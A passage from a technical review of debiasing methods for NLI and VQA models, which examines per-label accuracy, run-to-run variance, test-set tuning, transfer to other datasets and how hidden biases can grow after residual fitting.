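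Debiasing lowers overall accuracy more in weaker networks. In Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' SNLI experiments, the product raised InferSent's accuracy on the hard subset from 68.9% to 73.7%, a larger gain than BERT's, but lowered its accuracy on the whole test set by nearly 4 points. Since about a third of the test set is hard, these figures imply that accuracy on the easy pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier labels correctly, fell from about 92% to 84%. With focal loss, it fell to 74%, while accuracy on the hard pairs rose by 4 points. For BERT, the product gained 1.6 points on the hard pairs and lost about 1.4 on the easy ones, which are twice as numerous.

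### Accuracy on each label

The same total on HANS can hide very different behaviour. Averaging the published scores over the three types of pair gives the following accuracies for BERT:

| | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frozen bias-only model** | | | |
| Standard training | 98.4 | 26.4 | 62.4 |
| Plain product | 64.7 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| Reweighting by 1 − B_y | 77.7 | 60.6 | 69.2 |
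| Learned-mixin | 98.1 | 29.9 | 64.0 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 96.1 | 36.2 | 66.2 |
| **Joint training** | | | |
| Standard training | 98.4 | 25.4 | 61.9 |
| Plain product | 96.0 | 36.6 | 66.3 |
| Focal loss | 90.0 | 48.5 | 69.3 |

The two products have similar totals, but the frozen version gains 45 points on non-entailed pairs and loses 34 on entailed ones, while the jointly trained version gains 11 and loses 2. The frozen version would look far better if only the non-entailed half were reported, although someone who needed a model to recognise valid inferences would probably prefer the jointly trained version.

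The method itself causes part of the loss on entailed pairs. Since every HANS hypothesis uses only words from its premise, the overlap features have nearly the same values within each type of pair, and so do the bias-only model's probabilities. The ideal main model divides by those probabilities, which lowers the odds of entailment by about the same factor for every pair of that type. This effectively raises the threshold for predicting entailment. Some increase is justified, because the threshold from standard training reflects data in which complete overlap usually meant entailment. But a higher threshold does not make the model better at distinguishing valid inferences from invalid ones.

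On pairs that only share words, the frozen product lowered total accuracy from 72.7% to 67.5%. Accuracy fell 43 points on entailed pairs and rose 32 points on non-entailed pairs. It rose on the other two types, from 53.7% to 66.2% for unbroken stretches and from 60.8% to 70.1% for grammatical units. One could separate a shift in threshold from better discrimination by measuring how often a model gives a random entailed pair a higher entailment score than a random non-entailed pair, since this measure does not depend on the threshold.

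Scores for each label also matter on the stress tests that He and colleagues used. These tests attach phrases that add a negation or lower the word overlap, and either change should mislead a biased model into rejecting entailment. The table gives F1 scores for entailment.

| | Standard training | Hypothesis only | Bag of words | Handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Negation test** | | | | |
| BERT | 2.4 | 7.3 | 17.9 | 4.3 |
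| Decomposable Attention | 17.4 | 11.8 | 28.4 | 24.7 |
| ESIM | 12.0 | 22.8 | 32.7 | 15.8 |
| **Overlap test** | | | | |
| BERT | 19.2 | 27.5 | 18.3 | 15.0 |
| Decomposable Attention | 46.7 | 41.6 | 35.2 | 42.2 |
| ESIM | 27.6 | 37.5 | 30.4 | 39.2 |

He and colleagues write that all the debiased models improve on entailment, but only 12 of the 18 entailment scores rise. The two smaller networks also score lower on the other labels. For example, when Decomposable Attention is debiased with the bag-of-words model, its F1 on contradiction in the negation test falls from 47.3 to 21.4.

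He and colleagues attribute the small gains to the other ways the attached phrases disturb a network, and the bias-only models' scores support this. On the negation test, the hypothesis-only model has an F1 of 41.2 on entailment and the handcrafted one 37.5, while BERT with standard training has 2.4. The bias-only models mostly don't share the problem that makes BERT fail here, so residual fitting has little to discount.

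### Differences between training runs

BERT's scores on HANS depend heavily on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. They changed only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of the network. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On non-entailed HANS pairs, it varied much more:

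| Non-entailed pairs | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words only | 5% | 28% | 55% | 12 |
| Unbroken stretch | 1% | 5% | 14% | 2 |
| Grammatical unit | 3% | 13% | 24% | 4 |

On one of the simplest patterns, where the subject and object swap places, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, and their MNLI scores would not have shown which models did well and which did badly.

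With a standard deviation of 12, the difference between two single runs of identical training has a standard deviation of about 17 points. Averaging eight runs on each side reduces this to 6. A claim about this type of pair therefore needs many runs or a very large effect. The overall HANS score varies less between runs, because these pairs make up only a sixth of the set. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.9 points for standard training and 0.6 for the product, over four runs each. The product's gain of 4.4 points is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

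Averages can also be misleading when runs fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work on the same 100 models. The models lie in two regions of parameter space, separated by a barrier of higher loss, and grouping them by accuracy on the shared-word pairs gives almost the same split. Training seems to reach one of two solutions, so a higher average after debiasing may mean that more runs reached the better solution, not that every run improved a little. It therefore helps to publish every run's score.

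*UNMASK* (2026) applies product of experts to BERT using automatically discovered bias features. HANS accuracy rose from 52.4% to 63.8%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.6% to 83.7%. On HANS's non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, accuracy rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, but with a standard deviation of 18.9 points over three runs.

The baselines in these studies differ as much as their results. BERT with standard training scores 52.4% on HANS in *UNMASK*, about 57% on average over McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 runs, and 62.4% in Clark and colleagues' work. This 10-point range is about twice the gain from the product of experts in the 2019 studies. Clark and colleagues' baseline averages eight runs, too many for chance to explain its gap from the 100-run average, so details of the training set-up must matter too. A debiased score is informative only when compared with a baseline from the same code,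 because a baseline copied from another paper can create or erase an apparent improvement.

### Settings chosen with test scores

Much of learned-mixin's success comes from the entropy penalty, whose strength Clark and colleagues chose using test scores. Removing the penalty lowers learned-mixin's score from 52.1% to 48.7% on VQA-CP, and from 47.8% to 41.2% on the TriviaQA-CP questions about places, where it then does no better than standard training.

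Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' focal loss scored 69.3% on HANS with the default exponent of 2. To compare their method with learned-mixin on equal terms, they tried five exponents and kept the one with the best HANS score, which was 3. The HANS score rose to 72.0%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.8%. Choosing among five exponents by HANS score thus added 2.7 points, more than half of what the plain product gains over standard training in the same study.

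Ordinary validation data cannot replace the test set for tuning, because it has the same biases as the training data, so tuning on it favours the setting that debiases least. Clark and colleagues suggest using a development set with a related but different shift, but none of their datasets had one. The held-out counterexamples that Zhao and colleagues used are one substitute. Without such data, the most trustworthy figures are those for the plain product and simple reweighting, because neither method has a debiasing strength to tune.

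### Tests that a reversed bias can pass

A model can raise its VQA-CP score just by avoiding the usual training answers, so scores should be compared with those of methods that do this deliberately. Teney and colleagues built several such methods in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. One ignores the image and draws an answer at random for each type of question, favouring answers that were rare in training. Another takes a normally trained network and forbids its top answer.

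The table compares them with learned-mixin. The held-out column gives accuracy on 8,000 questions that Teney and colleagues set aside from the VQA-CP training data, and the remaining columns give accuracy on the test set. "Other" covers questions whose answer is not yes, no, or a number.

| | Held-out | Test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
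| Learned-mixin | – | 48.8 | 72.8 | 14.6 | 45.6 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | – | 52.0 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 |
| Random answers, inverted | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Top answer forbidden | 30.9 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
| Random-image penalty | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |

Using only the first few words of each question, inverted guessing beats learned-mixin with the penalty by 11 points on yes/no questions and 18 on number questions. Learned-mixin also gains most on these two types, which account for about nine tenths of its advantage over standard training, with or without the penalty, based on the weights that these scores imply. On the other questions, where inverted guessing is useless, learned-mixin gains 1.6 points without the penalty and 3.0 with it. This smaller gain is better evidence that the debiased model uses the image more.

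The entropy penalty raises the exponent on the bias-only probabilities, which makes inversion more likely. Adding it raised accuracy on number questions from 14.6% to 31.1%. The plain product, whose exponent is fixed at 1, gained less than a percentage point overall on VQA-CP.

Most researchers check in-distribution accuracy by retraining their method on the original dataset, VQA v2, which understates how much accuracy the method loses. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so the method has much less bias to invert and lowers accuracy less. The last row of the table is a network that Teney and colleagues trained on extra copies of the questions with random images, penalising it for giving the correct answer to those copies. Its accuracy was 10.5 points below that of standard training on held-out VQA-CP data, but only 2.7 points below after retraining on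 VQA v2. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same model on both held-out training data and the shifted test set, and concentrating on the "other" questions.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They studied two methods that train a network to look at the image regions people consider relevant. Both raised VQA-CP accuracy from 40.1% to between 48% and 49%. When the researchers replaced the human annotations with irrelevant or random regions, the scores stayed within 0.3 points of the originals. Accuracy on the training data fell in every version, which suggests that the methods helped by making the network fit the training answers less closely.

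Shrestha and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. With the penalty applied to just 1% of the training data, the model scored 48.9% on VQA-CP, compared with 48.7% for learned-mixin without its own penalty. A gain of nine or ten points on this test therefore doesn't require knowledge of the bias. They recommend reporting training accuracy alongside test accuracy, because a method that merely unlearns the training answers will lower training accuracy as it raises test accuracy.

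The hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI have a milder form of this weakness, but the balanced pairs of FEVER-Symmetric rule it out. Product of experts raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 56.5% to 66.3%. This is therefore the cleanest of the early results, although Xiong and colleagues later found smaller gains from the same starting point.

### A stronger pretrained model instead

A practitioner could also skip debiasing and start from a better network. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained ten models on MNLI in the standard way. They also debiased the smaller of two BERT models, using Clark and colleagues' overlap features.

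| | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, standard training | 63.8 | 83.5 |
| BERT-base, reweighting | 69.2 | 84.2 |
| BERT-base, plain product | 71.0 | 82.8 |
| BERT-large, standard training | 70.4 | 85.7 |
| RoBERTa-base, standard training | 72.0 | 87.4 |
| XLNet-large, standard training | 76.7 | 89.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, standard training | 80.0 | 89.9 |

Debiasing BERT-base with the product improved its HANS score about as much as moving to BERT-large. RoBERTa-base, which has the same architecture and about the same size as BERT-base but was pretrained more extensively, scored slightly higher than the debiased model. It also gained 4 points on MNLI, where debiasing with the product slightly lowered the score. RoBERTa-large gained 16 points on HANS without using any information about the bias. InferSent, Decomposable Attention and ESIM, which had no comparable pretraining, all scored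 between 49% and 54%.

Pretraining probably helps by teaching constructions that are rare in MNLI, but it did not remove the problem. If RoBERTa-large labels nearly all the entailed pairs correctly, as BERT does, a total accuracy of 80% means that it still mislabels about two in five non-entailed pairs. This fits the 56.2% accuracy that Joshi and colleagues measured on those pairs.

The size of the advantage also depends on the training set-up. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, a survey by Du, He and colleagues (2022), cites a gap of about 20% between RoBERTa-base and BERT-base on HANS, compared with 8 points in the table. The survey also finds that larger versions of a network consistently generalise better, and that longer training on the task can help a lot. A debiasing method should therefore also beat a baseline trained for longer, particularly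 since He and colleagues trained their debiased BERT for twice as many passes as the standard one.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues also targeted two other biases, with much less success. For hypothesis-only bias, their bias-only model was RoBERTa-base, which labels 60.4% of MNLI pairs correctly without the premise. Accuracy on SNLI's hard subset fell from 72.2% to 71.8% with the product and rose to 72.6% with reweighting. For sentence length, the gains on a matching stress test were half a point or less. They conclude that debiasing against a known bias improves scores on the corresponding test, but their figures clearly support this only for word overlap. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did report a gain on the hard subset. One difference is that they trained their models on SNLI itself, while Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained theirs on MNLI.

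### Language models of 2025 and 2026

Large language models can answer inference questions from instructions alone, without training on SNLI or MNLI, but the old problem matters again when they are fine-tuned on such data. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) found that fine-tuning large models on inference data improved in-distribution accuracy but came with a large drop on out-of-distribution data. The models were still substantially more robust than encoders, the family that includes BERT and RoBERTa.

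The same weakness appears in a more specific form on HANS. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.6% on HANS, labelling 98.9% of the entailed pairs correctly but only 42.3% of the others. Its accuracy on MNLI was about 92%, which is more typical of a model trained on that dataset than of one following instructions. Llama 3.1 8B is more than twenty times the size of RoBERTa-large but scored 9 points lower on HANS, although the comparison is rough because the training set-ups differ.

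Little has changed for small encoders. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), BERT models trained on MNLI answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs. Since half the pairs are entailed, their accuracy was at most 55.3%.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) compares a fine-tuned encoder with newer models by deleting all the nouns from the test sentences and measuring how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remains. A model that depends on negation words and similar cues should lose less accuracy than one that depends on meaning. On MNLI, RoBERTa-base trained on the dataset kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 56% for GPT-4o, 49% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 36% for Mistral Large 3. RoBERTa was also the most accurate on the intact sentences, at 87.8% compared with 81.5% for GPT-4o, as one would expect if part of its advantage came from cues specific to MNLI.

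This pattern doesn't hold on every dataset. On RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, RoBERTa kept only 19% of its above-chance accuracy and GPT-4o kept 48%. On ANLI, whose writers tried to find examples that existing models got wrong, all four models kept about a quarter. The remaining words can also carry real evidence about the label, so keeping a high share of accuracy is a sign of possible shortcuts but doesn't measure them directly.

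Residual fitting requires changing the training loss, which is usually not possible when fine-tuning a closed model through its provider's interface. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* changes the training data instead. Prioritizing more complex training examples improved accuracy on the challenging out-of-distribution datasets. Replacing some examples with text written by a language model helped mainly on the easier datasets, because the generated examples were often too simple. Asking the language model for more complex examples improved accuracy on both the easier and the challenging datasets.

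## Testing the model on other biases and other datasets

A model that scores higher on the targeted challenge set may have learned the task better, or it may only have stopped using one cue. Two other kinds of test help distinguish these cases: challenge sets for biases that the bias-only model did not capture, and ordinary datasets that other people collected for the same task. A method can pass one kind of test and fail the other, because a model may drop one cue and rely more on another, and an ordinary dataset may contain the same biases as the training data.

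### Debiasing against one bias and testing on another

Two studies, one by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues and one by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, debiased BERT on MNLI against one bias and tested it on another. Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues (2020) repeated the test in *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures*, with five runs per method and the same training settings throughout. The table shows the product-of-experts results from all three studies. The hard subset comes from MNLI in the first two studies and from SNLI in the third.

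| | Hard subset | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues** | | | |
| Standard training | 77.6 | 61.9 | 84.5 |
| Hypothesis-only product | 79.2 | 60.4 | 84.9 |
| Overlap product | 77.9 | 66.3 | 84.6 |
| Both bias-only models | 78.6 | 68.0 | 84.4 |
| **Moosavi and colleagues** | | | |
| Standard training | 75.3 | 57.0 | 84.2 |
| Hypothesis-only product | 77.8 | 59.5 | 83.3 |
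| Overlap product | 73.2 | 68.7 | 82.6 |
| **Liu, Zheng and colleagues** | | | |
| Standard training | 72.2 | 63.8 | 83.5 |
| Hypothesis-only product | 71.8 | 63.8 | 83.3 |
| Overlap product | 71.4 | 71.0 | 82.8 |
| Three bias-only models | 71.3 | 61.5 | 81.2 |

Debiasing helps mostly on the test set for the bias it targets, and little on the other. In the first study, the hypothesis-only product gained 1.7 points on the hard subset and lost 1.5 on HANS. That loss is smaller than the standard deviation of the baseline's HANS score (1.9 points), so it is best treated as no change.

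In the second study, overlap debiasing clearly reduced accuracy on the hard subset. It fell by 2.1 points, with standard deviations of only 0.6 and 0.2 between runs. The same models also lost 1.6 points on MNLI as a whole, so most of the drop may be a general loss of accuracy rather than heavier reliance on the hypothesis. The overlap product in the first study kept its MNLI accuracy and lost nothing on the hard subset, which fits this reading.

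Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran a wider set of tests, including one on MNLI pairs whose hypothesis has a word pattern typical of the wrong label. The overlap product lowered accuracy there from 73.9% to 70.1%, a loss of 14 pairs in a set of only about 370. But reweighting with the same overlap features lowered accuracy on this set by 3.3 points while raising it by 0.7 on MNLI, and a general loss of accuracy can't explain that drop.

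Some gains did carry over to tests where ignoring a similar cue helps. The overlap product raised accuracy from 85.6% to 87.8% on pairs where the hypothesis is the premise with a word or two changed, for example to an antonym. The two sentences in these pairs have high overlap but often contradict each other, much like those in the difficult half of HANS. The hypothesis-only product gained 3.5 points on pairs where individual words mislead a simple classifier.

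Debiasing against sentence length had the worst balance of gains and losses. The length features are weak; a classifier that uses them labels only 41.3% of MNLI pairs correctly. The product gained half a point on the matching stress test but lost 4.3 points on HANS, where reweighting lost 6.9. The study does not explain these losses. All these figures are medians of three runs.

A model can also have a bias that its training data lacks. Moosavi and colleagues used SWAG, a dataset where the model reads a description of a situation and picks the most plausible of four continuations. A bias-only model with overlap features scores 26% on it, about the same as guessing. BERT trained on SWAG scored 81.1% on ordinary questions. The researchers then replaced one wrong continuation with a near copy of the description, with its subject and object swapped. Accuracy fell to 27.7%, mostly because BERT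 picked the copy. Residual fitting could not have helped, because when the bias-only model is no better than guessing, the main model just gets standard training.

Work on social prejudice, the other sense of "bias", has found a similar pattern in newer models. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten language models, targeting bias about gender, profession, religion or race one at a time. Targeting one often changed the model's bias on the others. None of the four methods is residual fitting, so this is an analogy and not direct evidence.

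### Debiasing against several biases at once

If each bias needs its own correction, several bias-only models can be used together. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues multiplied in the predictions of both their bias-only models and gained 1.1 points on the hard subset and 6.2 on HANS. They had expected slightly lower scores on both tests than with separate debiasing. The score on the hard subset was slightly lower, but the HANS score was higher than with the overlap model alone.

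When Liu, Zheng and colleagues multiplied in the predictions of three bias-only models, for overlap, hypothesis and length, HANS accuracy fell to 61.5%, lower than with standard training. The length model may be responsible, since it lowers HANS accuracy on its own. The hypothesis-only model may also contribute, because it is a full RoBERTa-base and may have learned part of the task. A third possibility is that the bias-only models detect the same pattern, which is then counted twice. All three explanations are conjecture, because neither study varies these factors one at a time.

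Combining the predictions of three separately debiased models worked much better. This ensemble scored 72.5% on HANS, above its best member's 69.2%, and 84.5% on MNLI. Its members used reweighting, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of the product of three bias-only models. The study doesn't report an ensemble of three standard BERT models, which might also have outscored a single one. In a separate experiment, an ensemble of three RoBERTa-large models scored 77.5% on HANS compared with 79.6% for one, so ensembling alone doesn't reliably help. The debiased ensemble only matched the baseline on the word-pattern set, at 73.9%, and it takes three times as much compute to run.

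Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, took a more cautious approach for question answering. They trained four bias-only models. One reads only the question word (such as "when"), one reads only the sentence most similar to the question, one reads the passage without the question, and one is a small general network. Their method works as follows:

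1. For each example, take each bias-only model's probability for the correct answer, or zero if its prediction is wrong.
2. Multiply this by 1 − (the bias-only model's accuracy / the accuracy of a normally trained teacher), so that a bias found in much of the dataset counts less.
3. Use the smallest of the four results as the strength of the correction.

Taking the minimum limits the correction to examples that all four bias-only models answer correctly. These make up 3.4% of the examples in SQuAD, whereas 61.9% are answered correctly by at least one of the models. A product would discount all four predictions and so lose far more of the training signal. The second step also corrects least for the most widespread biases, which is the reverse of the usual approach. This protects the training signal, but it would leave a model vulnerable if such a bias did not hold in new data.

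### The conflict over hypothesis-only debiasing and HANS

He and colleagues reported a result that doesn't fit the first table. Training BERT in a product with a hypothesis-only model raised its F1 on non-entailed HANS pairs of the shared-words type from 7.8 to 79.8, even though the hypothesis-only model has no information about overlap.

Their scores are F1 scores, while the others are accuracies. Half of the pairs of each type are entailed, so the F1 scores for the two labels together determine the accuracy. The first two rows below show the accuracies converted from F1. The third row comes from Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), whose paper *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* examines how BERT and its successors come to do well on challenge sets. They trained BERT in the standard way for 20 passes over MNLI and kept the version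 with the best in-distribution accuracy.

| | Shared words only | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, standard, 4 passes | 52 | 50 | 53 | 52 |
| He and colleagues, hypothesis-only product, 8 passes | 83 | 56 | 63 | 67 |
| Tu and colleagues, standard, up to 20 passes | 76 | 53 | 59 | 63 |
| Moosavi and colleagues, standard | 63 | 52 | 56 | 57 |
| Moosavi and colleagues, hypothesis-only product | 67 | 53 | 59 | 60 |

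Longer training is the best-supported explanation. The debiased model was trained for twice as many passes as its baseline. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three passes, but HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Their standard model scored 11 points higher on HANS than the four-pass baseline in the first row, which is most of the debiased model's 15-point gain. Both gains were mostly on pairs that only share words.

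The same study explains this distribution. The researchers counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and 85% of them are of the shared-words type. A model takes longer to learn from these few examples than from the rest. The researchers tested this by removing non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those with the most overlap. As they removed more, HANS accuracy fell until most models were close to chance. Removing the same number of random examples made no difference.

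He and colleagues do not report results for a standard BERT trained for eight passes, and 20 passes with selection is not equivalent, so the exact comparison remains untested. They added the extra passes because training converged slowly, so some of the additional training only made up for smaller gradients.

Chance probably widened the gap but cannot account for all of it. Converted in the same way, accuracy on the non-entailed shared-words pairs was about 4% for the baseline and 69% for the debiased model. The baseline did about as badly as the worst of the 100 BERT models that McCoy, Min and Linzen trained, and the debiased model did better than the best of them.

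A more powerful bias-only model is an unlikely explanation. The hypothesis-only model of Liu, Zheng and colleagues was more accurate than that of He and colleagues, but using it did not change the HANS score.

Hypothesis-only debiasing could plausibly affect overlap bias indirectly, but none of these studies tested this. A non-entailed hypothesis made up of the premise's words often lacks the negation or added detail that would reveal its label. A hypothesis-only model would then tend to predict entailment, and residual fitting would emphasise the example. This mechanism should operate in every study, so the smallest observed effects limit how strong it can be. With equal training, HANS accuracy changed by −1.5 and +2.5 points. Of the three gains in the last two rows, only the 2.8-point gain on grammatical units is more than twice its standard error. Hypothesis-only debiasing therefore probably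 has little or no effect on HANS accuracy.

### Accuracy on datasets from other sources

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also trained models on SNLI with a hypothesis-only bias model and tested them on 12 other datasets. Some of these have only two labels, so the researchers merged the model's labels to match. On SciTail, for example, they counted "contradiction" as "neutral". The table gives BERT's accuracy with standard training, and how many points the product changed the accuracy of BERT and of InferSent, an older network.

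| Target dataset | BERT, standard | Change, BERT | Change, InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail (science questions) | 67.6 | +3.8 | −1.1 |
| SPR (properties of a verb's participants) | 59.9 | +2.6 | +9.2 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 67.8 | +0.8 | +4.6 |
| JOCI (common-sense inference) | 50.1 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| DPR (pronoun resolution) | 49.5 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 54.1 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
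| MPE (several premises) | 69.5 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| ADD1 (an added adjective) | 87.3 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| FN+ (paraphrases) | 53.2 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| SICK (compositional meaning) | 57.1 | +0.2 | +1.7 |
| MNLI, matched | 74.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 74.0 | −0.5 | +0.8 |

BERT improves by 0.2 to 3.8 points on ten datasets and does worse on the two from MNLI. The losses fit the theory because MNLI has very similar biases to SNLI, so a model that stops using those cues should do no better on MNLI and may do worse.

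The ten gains are less impressive than they first appear. Their median is 0.6 points, and one is on DPR, where every model is close to chance. The largest is on SciTail, but the method makes InferSent worse on that dataset. Both networks improve on SPR, but that dataset alone accounts for more than half of InferSent's average relative gain.

### What tuning on the target does to the claim

The researchers chose the strength exponent α separately for nearly every dataset, using labelled development examples from that dataset. They tried seven values: 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They did not include the plain product, where α is 1. For InferSent, they also tuned the weight of the bias-only model's own loss, for a total of 35 combinations.

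This limits what the experiment can show, because residual fitting is for situations where nobody has examples from the data on which the model will be used. Someone with labelled examples from that data could train on them or use them to choose among ordinary models. The results therefore support only the narrower claim that, for most of these datasets, some strength of debiasing beats one standard model.

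Selecting the best of seven models also raises the score by itself, and the standard model was not selected this way. Suppose debiasing has no effect and the seven models' true accuracies differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the development set identifies the best model, that model will beat the average by about 0.7 points, which is as large as the median gain in the table.

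Liu, Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of model selection without any debiasing. They trained BERT on MNLI and chose the version to test by its accuracy on either MNLI or the target dataset's development set. Selecting on the target dataset added 1.0 point on SICK, 1.2 on SciTail and 2.5 on DNLI, a collection of inference data converted from other tasks. The SICK gain is larger than the debiased BERT's, but the SciTail gain is less than a third of the debiased BERT's, so selection probably doesn't explain all of the SciTail improvement.

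The GLUE diagnostic set is a partial exception, because the researchers tuned for it on MNLI data. It is the closest to a fair test of transfer in the table, and the gain on it is only 0.6 points.

When Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested debiased models without tuning on the target datasets, the gains disappeared. Averaged over four general datasets (SICK, SciTail, the GLUE diagnostic set and RTE), standard training scored 58.0, the hypothesis-only product 56.7, the overlap product 56.6 and the product with three bias-only models 55.9. They also trained on MNLI instead of SNLI, so the studies differ in more than tuning. Hypothesis-only cues are weaker in MNLI, which leaves less to gain from removing them.

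### Transfer in question answering

Wu and colleagues also object to tuning on each target, and they tested on six question-answering datasets not used in training or tuning. They report that with a single training dataset, earlier debiasing methods, including that of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, gained less than half a point on average, while their own method gained about two points.

In its confidence-regularisation version, the method raised exact-match accuracy on the unseen datasets from 34.0% to 36.4% after training on Natural Questions, and from 25.9% to 26.7% after training on TriviaQA. In-distribution accuracy rose as well. All four bias-only models answer correctly on only 6.2% of TriviaQA examples, so the correction does not affect most of the data. The method also uses distillation, which may account for part of the gain.

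*Think Twice* trained BERT on SQuAD, debiased it against one feature at a time, and tested it on AdversarialQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Averaged over six features and the three datasets, learned-mixin with the entropy penalty lowered F1 by 5.3 points, while confidence regularisation raised it by 2.3. On Natural Questions alone, learned-mixin lowered F1 by between 6.4 and 21.4 points, depending on the feature. The loss was smallest for the distance between question words and the answer, the only feature used to set the penalty. Settings that suit one bias may therefore fail on another, even with the same training data and method.

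The study also shows that a model can improve on other datasets without relying less on a bias. It measured reliance on a feature by comparing accuracy between questions where the feature helps and questions where it doesn't. When confidence regularisation targeted word distance, F1 on the outside datasets rose by 2.8 points on average, but the model relied on word distance slightly more than before. A likely reason is that the same shortcut also works on the outside datasets. Every bias that RoBERTa-large learned from SQuAD also appeared when it was trained on at least one of the other datasets, and training on TriviaQA made all of them stronger.

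Accuracy on outside datasets shows whether a model is more useful on other data, which is often what a practitioner wants to know. But a rise or fall in accuracy does not prove that the model has become less or more biased. A separate test is needed to show whether debiasing caused the change.

### A minimal test suite

Claims of general robustness sometimes rest on much less evidence. In a 2026 study of SNLI, Mathew takes the debiased model's 31-point lead over hypothesis-only models as confirmation of genuine reasoning, although the standard model's lead is slightly larger.

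The suite below is an example for a model debiased against word overlap in MNLI. Each row addresses a problem that has produced a misleading result.

| Test | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training source | MNLI | A general loss of accuracy |
| Targeted challenge set, with a score for each label | HANS | A shift in threshold that only trades one kind of error for another |
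| The same bias in natural sentences | Held-out MNLI pairs with high overlap and no entailment | Improvement on the challenge set's templates only |
| Challenge sets for at least two other biases | The hard subset of MNLI and the length stress test | Harm to biases that nobody targeted |
| Several outside datasets, none of them used for tuning | SciTail, SICK and RTE, reported separately | An average that depends on one dataset |
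| An outside dataset with the same bias | SNLI | A gain from something other than debiasing |

The third row matters because HANS is unusually easy to learn. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, models trained directly on HANS examples quickly reached 100% accuracy. With the same number of examples from PAWS, a set of question pairs that use the same words in a different order, they struggled to reach 90%. Improvement on one set is also a poor predictor of improvement on the other. Moving from BERT-base to RoBERTa-large raised accuracy from 62.5% to 77.1% on HANS, but only from 36.1% to 39.5% on PAWS.

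The last row is a control. A model that no longer relies on a cue should not improve on data where the cue still works. If it does, the likely causes are longer training, distillation or chance variation between runs.

The baseline needs as many passes over the data and as many tuning attempts as the debiased model. A second baseline should add training data instead of debiasing. When Liu, Zheng and colleagues added SNLI and two other inference datasets to MNLI, RoBERTa-base rose from 72.0% to 77.0% on HANS and from 62.0 to 63.4 on the general average, with no loss on MNLI. None of the products of experts they tested on BERT improved both scores.

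The tests are also worth repeating on a second, stronger network. Moosavi and colleagues augmented each training sentence with a description of who does what, which improved BERT's accuracy on all three types of HANS pair but lowered RoBERTa's on all three. Finally, each method needs at least five runs. If the standard deviation on HANS is 3.4 points, as Tu and colleagues found, five runs per method can reliably detect only differences of more than about four points, roughly the gain from the plain product in the 2019 studies.

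## Finding out what the debiased model relies on instead

A model debiased against one cue may start relying on a hidden bias, meaning a bias in the training data that the bias-only model did not capture.

### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Adding a third cue to the earlier two-cue example shows how this happens. The targeted bias is still right in 90% of the training examples (odds of 9 to 1) and the task cue in 80% (4 to 1). The new cue is a hidden bias that is right in 85% (5.67 to 1) and is also independent of the others given the label. A well-trained model multiplies the odds of cues that agree and divides by the odds of a cue that disagrees.

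With standard training, the model takes a majority vote of the three cues, because any two outweigh the third. The other two cues together outweigh even the targeted bias, since 5.67 × 4 = 22.7, which is more than 9.

Exact residual fitting divides out the factor of 9. When the two remaining cues disagree, the hidden bias outweighs the task cue, 5.67 to 4. The debiased model therefore always chooses the label the hidden bias points to, and the task cue affects only its confidence.

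| Test data | Standard training | After residual fitting |
|---|---|---|
| All cues as in training | 94% | 85% |
| Targeted bias always wrong | 68% | 85% |
| Hidden bias always wrong | 72% | 0% |
| Both biases random | 65% | 50% |

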